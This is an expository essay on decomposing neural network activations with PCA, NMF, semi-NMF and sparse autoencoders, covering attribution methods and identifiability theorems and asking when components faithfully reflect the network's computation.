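# When low-rank decompositions of activations give faithful accounts of network computation

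## How activations are decomposed, and what a faithful decomposition would be

A neural network passes an input, such as an image or a passage of text, through a series of layers to produce an output. Each layer receives a list of numbers and produces a new list, called the layer's activation for that input. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, often rewrite activations as weighted sums of a fixed set of directions, or components. A few dozen components may be easier to understand than hundreds or thousands of raw numbers. The practice is older than deep learning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) mentions a 1991 study in which Elman applied principal component analysis to the hidden states of a small recurrent network to track how they changed as the network processed a sentence word by word.

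A decomposition is faithful when its components match variables that the network uses in later computation. Components can reconstruct the activations accurately and look meaningful to a person even if the network computes with something else. Faithfulness is much harder to establish than a good fit, and the decomposition methods do not test for it.

### From layers to a matrix

In a vision network, a layer's activation is a grid of vectors. Each position corresponds to a patch of the image, and its vector has one number per channel, often 256 or 512 in the deeper layers. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, each token (a word or piece of a word) has a running vector called the residual stream. Attention modules move information between tokens, multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) transform each token's vector separately, and both add their results to the stream. An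 MLP has an inner layer. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

There is no reason to expect each number in a residual stream vector to have a meaning by itself. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains this with a thought experiment in which any invertible linear map is applied to the vector and undone in the weights that follow. This changes every coordinate but leaves the model otherwise identical. Inside an MLP, the nonlinear function acts on one coordinate at a time, so the coordinates, or neurons, do have a special status. Even so, many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken,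 Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

So researchers look for better directions. They run the network on many inputs, record n activations of m numbers each, and stack them as the rows of a matrix X. Then they approximate it as a product:

X ≈ HW

Each of the k rows of W is a component, and each of the n rows of H holds the k coefficients for one activation. An activation is therefore approximately the sum of the components, each multiplied by its coefficient. With images, each row of X is the activation at one grid position of one image, so a column of H can be reshaped into a heat map for each image that shows where a component is strong.

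### PCA, NMF and semi-NMF

The classical methods all minimise ‖X − HW‖², the sum of squared differences between the matrix X and its approximation HW, but they place different constraints on H and W.

Principal component analysis (PCA) first subtracts the average activation and then requires the components to be orthogonal and of length one. The solution has a closed form, and no other choice of k components gives a smaller error. The explained variance is one minus the ratio of the remaining error to the total variation. Coefficients and components can both be negative, which makes them harder for people to interpret. Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk (2018) point out in *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery* that PCA components then partly cancel one another when they combine, so one component viewed alone shows little about what it contributes.

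Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) drops orthogonality and requires every entry of H and W to be zero or more. Nothing can cancel, so each component must be a part that adds to the whole. The data must also be non-negative, as ReLU activations always are. Collins and colleagues used that fact to apply NMF to a trained image classifier, by their account for the first time. They took sets of photographs of the same subject, sometimes only five, and factorized the activations of the deepest convolutional layer, increasing k from one. On pictures of a gymnast, a single component covered most of her body. Two components separated her midsection from her limbs, three separated her arms from her legs, and a fourth covered the beam. They scored the method by how well each heat map overlapped with human-drawn outlines of object parts. The overlap is good evidence that the layer groups image patches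 much as people do, but it doesn't show whether the classifier uses a part such as "limbs" to classify the picture.

In the same year, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) applied NMF to the image classifier GoogLeNet in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. They factorized each image's activations separately to reduce tens of thousands of neuron activations to a handful of groups that a person could browse. They preferred NMF because its groups seemed to them more independent and meaningful than those from unconstrained methods, though they said this was their experience and that they had not measured it.

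Many activations, including those of the residual stream and most modern MLPs, have mixed signs. Semi-NMF handles these by requiring only the coefficients to be non-negative and letting the components take any sign. Ding, Li and Jordan (2008), in *Convex and Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations*, derived it from k-means clustering. K-means assigns each data point to one of k cluster centres, which amounts to a factorization in which every row of the coefficient matrix H contains a single 1 and otherwise zeros. Semi-NMF allows the entries of H to be any non-negative numbers, so a point can belong to several clusters to different degrees. Their algorithm alternates between solving for the components exactly with the coefficients fixed and multiplying each coefficient by a positive factor chosen so that the error cannot increase.

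Semi-NMF's requirement that coefficients be non-negative reduces accuracy very little. On a small example of seven data points and two components, Ding and colleagues report an error of 0.27944, against 0.27940 for the best unconstrained factorization. *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms* (2014) shows that, for exact factorizations, semi-NMF needs at least as many components as an unconstrained method, and NMF at least as many as semi-NMF. But semi-NMF never needs more than one component beyond the unconstrained method, which is why the requirement generally has little effect. Signed coefficients can be made non-negative by adding one component equal to minus the sum of the others. The components then sum to zero, so adding the same constant to every coefficient of an activation leaves the total unchanged, and a large enough constant makes all the coefficients non-negative. A close fit from semi-NMF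 is therefore not evidence that the network works with non-negative quantities.

Researchers usually also want the factors to be sparse, meaning that most entries are zero. *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (2024) penalises large coefficients because it expects any one input to contain only a few concepts. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025) makes the components sparse instead. It factorises the MLP activations of Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2 with 100 to 400 components and keeps only the largest entries of each, so every component is a weighted group of relatively few neurons. Multiplying a component by the MLP's second matrix then gives what that group adds to the residual stream.

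All of this is low-rank approximation, because k is smaller than m, usually much smaller. For example, ten thousand activations of 512 numbers each make a matrix with about 5.1 million entries, while H and W with ten components have about 105,000 entries in total.

### Superposition and sparse dictionaries

A low-rank method cannot return more independent directions than the activation has dimensions. For language models this may be a serious limit, because of a hypothesis called superposition: a network may represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. (A feature, loosely, is a property of the input that the network keeps track of. The field has no agreed stricter definition.)

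Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in very small networks. They trained a model to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them through a ReLU. When the features were usually all present, the model represented only the two most important ones, at right angles, much as PCA would. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

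In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so when one feature is present at strength 1, projecting onto either neighbour's direction gives 0.31, and projecting onto either of the two remaining directions gives −0.81. The ReLU removes the negative values, and a small negative offset added before it can remove the 0.31 as well. If two features are present together, their interference adds up and mistakes become likely, so superposition is worthwhile only when features are rare. A space with many dimensions can hold far more features with little interference, because the number of directions that are almost at right angles to one another grows exponentially with the dimension.

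It is less certain that large models use superposition than the idea's popularity might suggest. Superposition would produce polysemantic neurons, but they have other possible causes. In an example from Bricken and colleagues, a single on-off neuron helps predict which of four equally likely tokens comes next, and each token has a matching input feature. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron even without superposition. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, and note that dictionary methods can return interpretable features even where there is no superposition.

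The main response to superposition has been the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rebuilds each activation from a few components out of a large learned dictionary. It writes an activation x as

x ≈ b + h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + … + hₚwₚ

where b is a fixed offset, the w's are p components of length one, and p is usually several times larger than m. An encoder, which consists of one matrix multiplication followed by a ReLU, computes the coefficients. Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary together to minimise

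‖x − x̂‖² + λ(h₁ + h₂ + … + hₚ)

averaged over a very large number of activations, where x̂ is the rebuilt activation. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, known as the L1 penalty, pushes coefficients towards zero, and λ sets how hard. Fixing the components' length matters here. Otherwise the autoencoder could halve every coefficient, double every component, and lower the penalty without becoming any sparser.

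The L1 penalty makes the autoencoder understate coefficients, an effect called shrinkage. If an activation is exactly a times one component, the autoencoder picks the h that minimises (a − h)² + λh, which is a − λ/2, so the coefficient is too small even when the component is exactly right. The top-k autoencoders in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) avoid shrinkage. They keep only the k largest coefficients for each activation, set the rest to zero, and are trained on reconstruction error alone. Here k is the number of components used on one input, not the size of the dictionary, and Barez and colleagues give 32 to 150 as its usual range. A variant, batch top-k, fixes the average number of components over a batch of inputs, so complicated inputs can use more components than simple ones.

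*Towards Monosemanticity* set the pattern for this work in 2023. Bricken and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on 8 billion activations from the 512-neuron MLP of a one-layer transformer. Their dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 components, and they studied one with 4,096 in detail. That dictionary has eight times as many directions as the activation space has dimensions, and its components alone take up about two million numbers, so it does not compress the space. The description is shorter only for individual inputs, where a short list of active components replaces 512 numbers. "Low-rank" therefore fits PCA and NMF but not, strictly speaking, an SAE.

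Recovering p coefficients from m numbers, with p larger than m, has no unique answer unless the coefficients are required to be sparse, and finding the sparsest answer exactly is NP-hard. Older dictionary-learning methods run a new search for a good approximation for every activation. Bricken and colleagues instead chose a one-step encoder, partly because it scales to billions of activations and partly because they worried that stronger methods could extract features from the activations that the network itself cannot. An MLP layer is about as powerful as the encoder, so the network can plausibly extract whatever the encoder can. Restricting the encoder in this way is sensible, but it doesn't show that the network uses the components the encoder finds.

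*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reports that sparse dictionaries had largely replaced PCA and NMF for language models by 2025. The older methods are still used as baselines and when the aim is a short list of components.

### Attribution

The objectives above depend only on X, so a component could account for much of the variance in a layer without affecting the network's output. Attribution takes the output into account by scoring how much each part of an activation contributed to it.

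The simplest score is gradient times activation. The gradient g lists how fast one chosen output number, such as the network's score for "Labrador retriever", rises as each entry of the activation increases. Multiplying each entry by its own gradient gives its attribution. Similarly, if component w has coefficient h in this activation, its attribution is h(w · g), the coefficient times the rate at which the output rises along w. Olah and colleagues used gradient times activation throughout *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, but warned that it is only a linear approximation and that nobody had yet found a clearly right method.

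The approximation can go badly wrong where the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, and so is the attribution, although x is the only thing that could have moved the output from 0 to 1. Their remedy, integrated gradients, compares the input with a chosen baseline, such as a black image or a vector of zeros, and averages the gradient along the straight line between the two. For entry i of an activation a with baseline a′, the score is

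(aᵢ − a′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(a′ + t(a − a′))/∂aᵢ dt

They defined the method for the inputs of a network, but it also applies to a hidden layer if F stands for all the computation after that layer. In the example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second half, so the average is ½, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1. This illustrates completeness, the property that the scores always add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline.

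Sundararajan and colleagues also prove that, among methods that integrate gradients along a single path, the straight line is the only path that always treats interchangeable variables alike. This does not fully settle which attribution method to use, because methods outside that class can give different answers. Take the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), and move from (0, 0) to (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller number all along the line. Shapley and Shubik's method, from economics, changes one variable at a time and averages over both orders, which gives each variable ½. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between the two answers somewhat subjective. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) draws the same conclusion from the several uniqueness proofs now available, each of which fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.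 The user also picks the baseline, so an attribution is best read as relative to a particular baseline and path.

Olah and colleagues suggest factorizing a layer's activations to learn what the network detected, its gradients to learn what would change the network's behaviour, and its attributions to learn what caused the present behaviour. These three matrices can yield different components for the same layer.

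### Four claims about a decomposition

A researcher who presents a set of components may be making any of four claims, in rising order of strength:

1. The components rebuild the activations.
2. The components preserve the output: the network behaves much the same when it runs on the rebuilt activations.
3. Changing a component changes the output in the way its interpretation predicts.
4. The components are the variables of the network's own algorithm.

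Only the last of these is faithfulness in the full sense, but papers often establish one and word their conclusions as if they had established the next.

Explained variance and reconstruction error measure only how closely a decomposition rebuilds the activations. Both depend on the size of the error, but the error's effect on the output also depends on its direction, because later layers may be insensitive to a large error in one direction and highly sensitive to a small one in another. Measuring that effect requires running the network with the rebuilt activations in place of the originals.

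If replacing the activations with their reconstruction preserves the network's output, the components together retain the information that the later layers use. This is little evidence for any individual component. When the number of components k equals the activation dimension m, any k independent directions, even random ones, reconstruct the activations exactly and so preserve the output.

Researchers test single components by changing them one at a time, either through ablation, which removes a component from the activation, or through steering, which adds more of it. Barez and colleagues list three criteria: removing the component should remove the behaviour (necessity), activating it alone should produce the behaviour (sufficiency), and other behaviours should stay the same (specificity). *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) places such tests in a scheme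 from Judea Pearl, a theorist of causal inference, who separates questions about what occurs together (association), what happens if one intervenes (intervention), and what would have happened in a particular case had something been different (counterfactuals). Observing that a component is active on French text shows only an association, whereas ablating it shows the effect of an intervention.

Successful interventions can still mislead about the algorithm. Suppose a layer holds two numbers, p and q, and the rest of the network computes ReLU(p) + ReLU(q). A researcher decomposes the layer into the sum s = p + q and the difference d = p − q, and hypothesizes that the output equals s. The two components together reconstruct the activation exactly, so they also preserve the output. Whenever p and q are both positive, the output equals s, and raising s by 1 raises the output by 1, as the researcher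 predicted. But the network applies ReLU to p and q separately before adding them. When p = 3 and q = −2, the output is 3, while the researcher would predict 1. Tests that covered only positive values of p and q would not reveal the mistake.

Researchers have found a direction in the residual stream that steers language models towards or away from refusing requests. Barez and colleagues caution that this does not show that the direction is the model's only representation of refusal, or a complete one. The example also shows that the four claims do not form a simple hierarchy, since one direction can steer behaviour reliably without belonging to any set of directions that reconstructs the activations.

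To show that components are the network's own variables, we would have to explain how earlier layers compute them and how later layers use them, and the explanation would have to hold on inputs chosen to break it. Activations alone cannot provide this explanation. Sharkey and colleagues observe that a sparse dictionary describes the inputs and outputs of a network's mechanisms, while the mechanisms themselves are in the weights and nonlinearities. Transcoders, which learn a sparse substitute for what a layer does to its input, are one attempt to get closer to the mechanisms.

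Bricken and colleagues asked in 2023 whether models are fundamentally made of features or whether features are only a convenient description after the fact. They left the question open, though they thought the recurrence of similar features in different models supported the first view. As a precaution, they trained their autoencoder without using the components' effects on the model's output, so those effects could serve as an independent check. The same check is available for PCA, NMF and semi-NMF on activations, but it is no longer independent if the factorization uses attributions or gradients, because information about the output has then already influenced the choice of components.

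## When the data allow only one decomposition

Two factorizations can fit the same activations exactly but have different components. The fit then gives no reason to prefer either set of components as the network's variables. So it matters whether a factorization is identifiable, meaning that the data determine it uniquely apart from the order and scale of its components. Order and scale don't matter because changing them can leave the fit the same, as when a component is doubled and its coefficients are halved. Each method narrows the choice with a different constraint, and there are theorems on when each constraint is enough to make the factorization identifiable.

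### Rotations and PCA

With two or more components and no constraint, the answer is never unique. Take any invertible k × k matrix Q. Then

X = HW = (HQ)(Q⁻¹W)

so the coefficients HQ and the components Q⁻¹W fit exactly as well as H and W, as Fu, Huang and colleagues (2018) point out in *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics*. If Q is a rotation, the new components are mixtures of the old ones and the new coefficients undo the mixing. For example, (w₁ + w₂)/√2 and (w₂ − w₁)/√2 can always replace w₁ and w₂. The fit settles which subspace the components span, but not which directions within it deserve to be called components.

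PCA chooses orthogonal directions and orders them by variance. The variance along a unit vector w is wᵀCw, where C is the covariance matrix of the activations. The principal components are the eigenvectors of C, and their variances are its eigenvalues. Suppose two components w₁ and w₂ have the same eigenvalue λ. Then the direction cos θ · w₁ + sin θ · w₂ has variance λ cos²θ + λ sin²θ = λ for every angle θ, so every orthogonal pair in that plane meets PCA's criteria equally well. Exact ties are rare in real data, but near-ties are almost as much of a problem, because a slightly different sample of inputs can rotate the axes substantially.

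When the eigenvalues all differ, the principal axes are unique, but only because PCA requires them to be perpendicular. Suppose a layer has two features, along (1, 0) and (1, 1)/√2, whose strengths vary independently with variance 1. The covariance matrix has rows (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5), and its eigenvalues are about 1.71 and 0.29. The first principal component lies at 22.5 degrees, halfway between the two features, and the second is perpendicular to it, so neither component matches a feature. If the features were perpendicular, the eigenvalues would be equal and PCA could return any pair of perpendicular axes.

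### NMF and the need for zeros

Non-negativity rules out many choices of Q, since neither HQ nor Q⁻¹W may contain a negative number, but often not enough to leave a single decomposition. For example, the two-channel activations (2, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 2) factor exactly with the components (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coefficients are then the activations' coordinates. They also factor exactly with the components (2, 1) and (1, 2). The first and last activations are then single components, and (1, 1) is the sum of one third of each component.

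Geometrically, the non-negative combinations of two components fill a wedge with its tip at the origin. The wedge must contain all the data, and it must stay inside the positive quadrant because the components have no negative entries. The narrowest wedge that works has edges along (2, 1) and (1, 2), and the widest is the whole quadrant. Any wedge in between also works, such as the one with edges along (3, 1) and (1, 3). Adding the activations (3, 0) and (0, 3), one on each axis, forces the wedge to reach both axes. It cannot go past them, so the only possible components are (1, 0) and (0, 1).

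Donoho and Stodden (2003), in *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?*, used the same geometry in any number of dimensions. They observed that the factorization can be unique only if the data contain zeros. If no entry is zero, there are always many factorizations, because one can start with one component per channel and add a small constant to every entry of every component, and the slightly narrower cone still contains all the data. With two channels and a constant of 1, for example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) become (2, 1) and (1, 2).

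The two activations on the axes have the most useful kind of zeros, because each contains only one component. Separability is the general condition that, for every component j, some activation has a non-zero coefficient only for j. Equivalently, k rows of H form a diagonal matrix with positive diagonal entries. *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* (2025) describes the idea's earlier use in remote sensing, where it is called the "pure-pixel assumption" and means that every material on the ground fills at least one pixel by itself.

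Separable coefficients are not enough to make plain NMF unique. If (2, 1) and (1, 2) are the true components in the original example, two of the three activations are pure, yet (1, 0) and (0, 1) also fit. The components must contain zeros as well. Donoho and Stodden's theorem therefore applies separability to the components, so that each has some channel in which it alone is non-zero, and also requires the data to include the parts in all their combinations.

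They tried this on 256 small drawings of a stick figure with four limbs, each in one of four positions. NMF recovered all 16 limb positions, but traces of the torso appeared in several of them. The torso is in every drawing, which violates the theorem's conditions. Since each drawing shows a given arm in exactly one of its four positions, attaching the torso to all four versions of that arm reproduces every drawing equally well. A network feature that is always active could be mixed into other features in the same way.

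Pure examples are a lot to ask for. According to *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2022), most data sets do not satisfy separability of both factors. Huang and colleagues found a weaker condition, as *On Identifiability of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2017) recounts. They call H "sufficiently scattered" if the non-negative combinations of its rows include the whole cone

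C = { x : x₁ + … + xₖ ≥ √(k − 1) · ‖x‖ }

and if a second, more technical requirement excludes some borderline cases. With three components, one can scale every row of H to sum to 1 and plot it as a point in a triangle whose corners are the pure components. The cone C then becomes the circle that just touches the triangle's three sides. Separability requires data at all three corners. Sufficient scattering only requires the shape spanned by the data to enclose the circle, which the six orderings of (3, 1, 0) do, although each of them mixes two components. With two components, √(k − 1) is 1 and C is the entire quadrant, so the weaker condition is no weaker. That is why the example above needed a point on each axis.

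If both H and W are sufficiently scattered, and k equals the rank of X, exact NMF has only one solution, up to the order and scale of the components. *Low-Rank Matrix Factorizations with Volume-based Constraints and Regularizations* (2024) calls this one of the least restrictive sufficient conditions for uniqueness. For W, the scattering condition applies to the columns, each of which lists how strongly the components use one channel.

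This theorem is hard to use in practice. Its conditions concern the true factors, which the researcher is trying to find, and Fu and colleagues say that conditions on X itself would be more appealing but are in general very hard to obtain. Real activations also don't factor exactly. And a unique solution may be computationally infeasible to find, since even deciding whether an exact NMF of a given size exists is NP-hard, as Hsu notes in lecture slides on *Non-negative matrix factorization*.

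Semi-NMF allows components with negative entries, so the wedge can always be widened, and non-negative coefficients alone never give a unique answer. For example, the five activations that had only one NMF also factor exactly with (3, −1) and (−1, 3). A researcher who wants a unique answer has to add a rule, such as choosing the components from among the activations. This rule works under separability, because no non-negative combination of the other activations can reproduce the pure ones. But on the three original points it would return (2, 1) and (1, 2) whether or not those were the true components, so its answer depends on the assumption that pure activations exist.

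### Sparse dictionaries

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved that sparsity can make both a dictionary and its coefficients unique, even when there are more components than dimensions. Let D be a matrix whose p columns are the components, so that an activation is x = Dh, and suppose that no activation uses more than k components. They require the dictionary to satisfy the spark condition:

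if Dh = Dh′, and h and h′ each have at most k non-zero entries, then h = h′.

Suppose each activation combines at most k components from a dictionary of p. Two different combinations of this kind always produce different activations exactly when any 2k components are linearly independent. The activation therefore needs at least 2k dimensions, but p can be far larger than that. Given this condition and enough varied data, any other dictionary of p components that rebuilds every activation from at most k of them is the same dictionary in a different order and scale.

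When k = 1, every activation is a multiple of a single component, so the data lie on p different lines through the origin. Any other dictionary of p components that also uses one at a time must therefore have exactly one along each line. When k = 2, the activations that use components 1 and 2 fill a plane, those that use components 1 and 3 fill another, and the two planes meet along the direction of component 1. Any other dictionary must reproduce all the planes and hence the lines where they meet. The proof of the general case needs a combinatorial lemma to show that the planes match up consistently.

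The theorem requires examples of every combination of k components. If the coefficients are random, k + 1 activations for each combination are enough with probability one. For 20 components used three at a time, there are 1,140 combinations, so 4,560 activations suffice. For 4,096 components used 32 at a time, a realistic size for an SAE, there are about 10⁸⁰ combinations, far more than the 8 billion activations Bricken and colleagues trained on. Hillar and Sommer's sample sizes are sufficient rather than necessary, and they expect better bounds are possible. I'd still be reluctant to rely on the theorem for language models, where many features rarely or never occur together.

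It also assumes noiseless data and a known p and k. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) removes one of these assumptions with a result that allows an unknown number of features and identifies the smallest sufficient set. According to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), it is poorly understood whether the dictionaries of trained SAEs satisfy such conditions.

### Atomic features

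In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) compare dictionaries of different sizes and sparsities. They postulate that a model's representation of any input is exactly a sum of at most K components from a fixed set of M, with non-negative coefficients. They call these components atoms and require them to satisfy a stronger form of the spark condition, in which the length of any combination of up to 2K atoms is at least a fixed fraction γ of the length of its coefficient vector.

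They call a rival dictionary efficient if it meets any one of three conditions:

- it has the same size M and the same sparsity K
- it uses fewer than K components per input
- it has fewer than M components and uses fewer than 2K per input.

The first theorem states that the atoms are the only efficient dictionary that describes every input exactly, so a smaller exact dictionary must sometimes use at least twice as many components. The theorem requires the inputs to be "rich", meaning that for every set of K atoms, the coefficients that occur must not all fit into finitely many lower-dimensional subspaces. This again requires every combination of K atoms to occur in the inputs.

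The theorem does not show that atoms exist, and Peng and colleagues note that one could take such a strong conclusion as a reason to doubt the postulate. After all, SAEs that differ only in their random seed learn partly different components. Their answer is a second theorem, about dictionaries too small to hold all the atoms. If such a dictionary uses the right sparsity and its error is within a constant factor of the best possible, it approximately recovers every atom whose frequency is at least

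C × (the summed frequencies of all atoms beyond the p most common)

where p is the dictionary's size and C is a constant. The data must also show each atom without each of the others reasonably often. Larger dictionaries should thus keep the common atoms and add rarer ones.

To test this, they trained top-k SAEs with 512 to 131,072 components on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. They counted two components as matching if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. This threshold allows an angle of about 45 degrees, but random directions in thousands of dimensions are almost never that close. About 70% of the components in the SAEs with 4,096 components had a match in every larger SAE. Between SAEs trained on different collections of text, 26% to 59% of components matched, compared with at most 15%, and typically about 1%, for PCA.

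The PCA comparison is weaker evidence than it appears, because when eigenvalues are nearly tied, individual principal components can differ greatly between two data sets that span much the same subspace. The persistence across sizes is more impressive, because it contradicts the common view that larger SAEs simply split components into finer ones, as happened to k-means clusters in the same experiments. But the theorem does not predict a figure like 70%, since it leaves C unspecified and guarantees only a shrinking fraction of the dictionary. Stable components could also reflect regularities of text that any reasonable sparse method would find. The tests do not yet cover the residual streams of language models, which Peng and colleagues name as a natural next step.

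A third theorem deals with hierarchies, in which a child feature such as "labrador" is present only when its parent "dog" is. Here the directions are no longer unique. For any λ ≥ 0,

h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ = (h₁ + λh₂)w₁ + h₂(w₂ − λw₁)

and if h₂ is positive only when h₁ is, the new coefficients are non-negative and active on exactly the same inputs as the old ones. The data can settle when "labrador" is active without settling which direction stands for it, and anyone who steers a model needs the direction.

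Peng and colleagues predict that a large enough SAE will have separate components for parent and child. On hierarchies of word prefixes, places and species, average recovery at every level was best in the two largest sizes. A component for words beginning with "a" became less complete as the SAE grew, then recovered at larger sizes. The dip disappeared when they raised k, the number of components allowed per input, in the smaller SAEs to match the largest ones, so the dip was probably caused by too low a k.

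### Different objectives, different optima

The prediction about parents and children fails for SAEs trained with an L1 penalty. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) derives conditions that every optimum of the L1 objective must satisfy, whatever the data. One condition restricts the coefficients of other components while a given component is off. For any pair, if the second component's coefficient is shifted to have mean zero and then scaled so that its minimum is −1, the negative of the cosine of the angle between the two components must lie within the range that this rescaled coefficient covers while the first component is off.

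Whenever "dog" is off, "labrador" is off too, so its rescaled coefficient is always −1. The cosine between the two components must then be 1, which means they are identical. An optimal dictionary therefore cannot contain both a parent and its child as separate components.

Suppose the directions for "dog" and "labrador" are at right angles and an input contains both at strength 1. Using both components gives an L1 penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single component pointing along their sum rebuilds the same activation with a coefficient of √2, or about 1.41. The L1 penalty therefore favours one component for labradors and another for the remaining dogs. A top-k SAE has no penalty on coefficient size, so it can keep the "dog" and "labrador" components as long as k is large enough to include both.

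If the number of components is unlimited, the same pressure leads an L1 dictionary to one component for every direction in which data lie, measured from the offset b. The dictionary would then list the inputs rather than their parts. Peng and colleagues, however, expect growing dictionaries to approach the atoms. The two results are compatible because they concern different objectives, but they show that a researcher's choice of sparsity measure influences which decomposition is found.

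Dorrell checked an existing SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 small and found no violations of the condition among 14 million pairs of components on the kind of text used to train it. The SAE did violate the condition on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code, so the condition is not trivially true. Because the L1 penalty would keep parent and child pairs out of such an SAE anyway, we can infer little from their absence about whether GPT-2 represents hierarchies.

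### Why a trained autoencoder can miss the optimum

Even if the best dictionary is unique, training may not find it. The objective is non-convex, so the average of two good solutions can be a bad one. For instance, swapping two components gives an equally good dictionary, but averaging it with the original makes the two components identical. Gradient descent can therefore settle in a local minimum that is worse than the best solution. Safran and Shamir showed in 2018 that such minima are common even in simple two-layer ReLU networks, and *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) relates their result to dictionary learning. Dorrell shows that the L1 problem has a convex form once the dictionary has at least N(N + 1)/2 components for N activations, but 8 billion activations would require about 3 × 10¹⁹ components.

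The one-step encoder can also give worse coefficients than a full search would find, a shortfall called the amortisation gap. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that the gap cannot be zero for an encoder made of one matrix multiplication and a ReLU if there are more features than dimensions and two or more can be present at once, even when the sparse coefficients are in principle recoverable.

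The proof uses the values the encoder computes just before the ReLU. When feature 1 is present alone at strength 1, the encoder must produce 1 in position 1 and zero or less everywhere else, so that the ReLU leaves only the 1. The same holds for feature 2 and position 2. When both features are present, their values add, because everything before the ReLU is linear. Position 1 must still equal 1, so feature 2 must contribute exactly 0 there. Repeating this for every pair shows that each feature affects only its own position. This would require p independent directions, but the features all pass through an activation with only m dimensions, and m is smaller than p.

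This is a worst-case result about recovering every possible sparse combination exactly. An encoder can still be approximately right on most inputs. The argument about pairs no longer applies if features are so rare that two almost never occur together. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that an SAE can then recover the features fully, provided that it has enough components and no two feature directions have a positive dot product. Features in language models are unlikely to be that rare, since SAEs typically use dozens of components per token.

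O'Neill and colleagues found that slower methods recovered known features more accurately in synthetic data, and then compared three encoders on layer 9 of GPT-2 small. GPT-4o wrote an explanation of each component from examples, and a second copy used it to predict where the component would be active. The median score was about 0.6 for the standard SAE and 0.83 for an encoder with an extra hidden layer. But it was also about 0.6 for sparse coding, which runs the full search and should have the smallest gap. O'Neill and colleagues suspect they did not train sparse coding well, but the experiment doesn't show that closing the gap made the components easier to explain.

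It also leaves open Bricken and colleagues' worry that a stronger encoder might extract features that the network cannot. O'Neill and colleagues reply that a one-step encoder is too restrictive, because many rounds of attention and MLP computation have produced the activations. Their reply addresses how earlier layers wrote the information but not whether the next layer can read it, and a score for explanations does not measure that either. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* argues that the usual encoder is too simple to learn the solutions for which practical uniqueness theory exists, so researchers cannot assume that the theorems apply to the SAEs they train.

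### Uniqueness and the layers that follow

The theorems on NMF and sparse dictionaries take only the activations as input. Two networks with the same early layers produce the same matrix X, and therefore have the same unique decomposition, even if their later layers use the activations in completely different ways.

Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, do include the next step of the computation. They consider a classifier that applies a matrix U to its last layer of activations to predict labels, where the true label probabilities depend on hidden variables z through a matrix of rank r. If the layer has at least r dimensions and training reaches the best possible loss, they prove, the activation has the form

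Az + ν(z), with Uν(z) = 0.

The part of the activations that U acts on is linear in the hidden variables z. If z is sparse and the true projection A satisfies the spark condition, sparse recovery can find z from Az. With fewer than r dimensions, the best activations are generally not linear in z, so the premise of the dictionary theorems fails. In simulations with r = 8, a nonlinear encoder did better than a linear one below eight dimensions, and both had almost zero error at eight or more.

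The other part, ν(z), has no effect on the output, so training does not constrain its form. It may be nonlinear, and the theorem does not limit its size. A researcher who factorizes the raw activations will fit ν(z) along with Az, and may find stable components in it.

The five activations from the NMF example show the same problem without any leftover part. Their only non-negative components are (1, 0) and (0, 1). But if the next layer computes only the sum of the two channels, the direction it reads is (1, 1), so it responds identically to (3, 0) and (0, 3).

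## Why structure in the activations need not be structure the network uses

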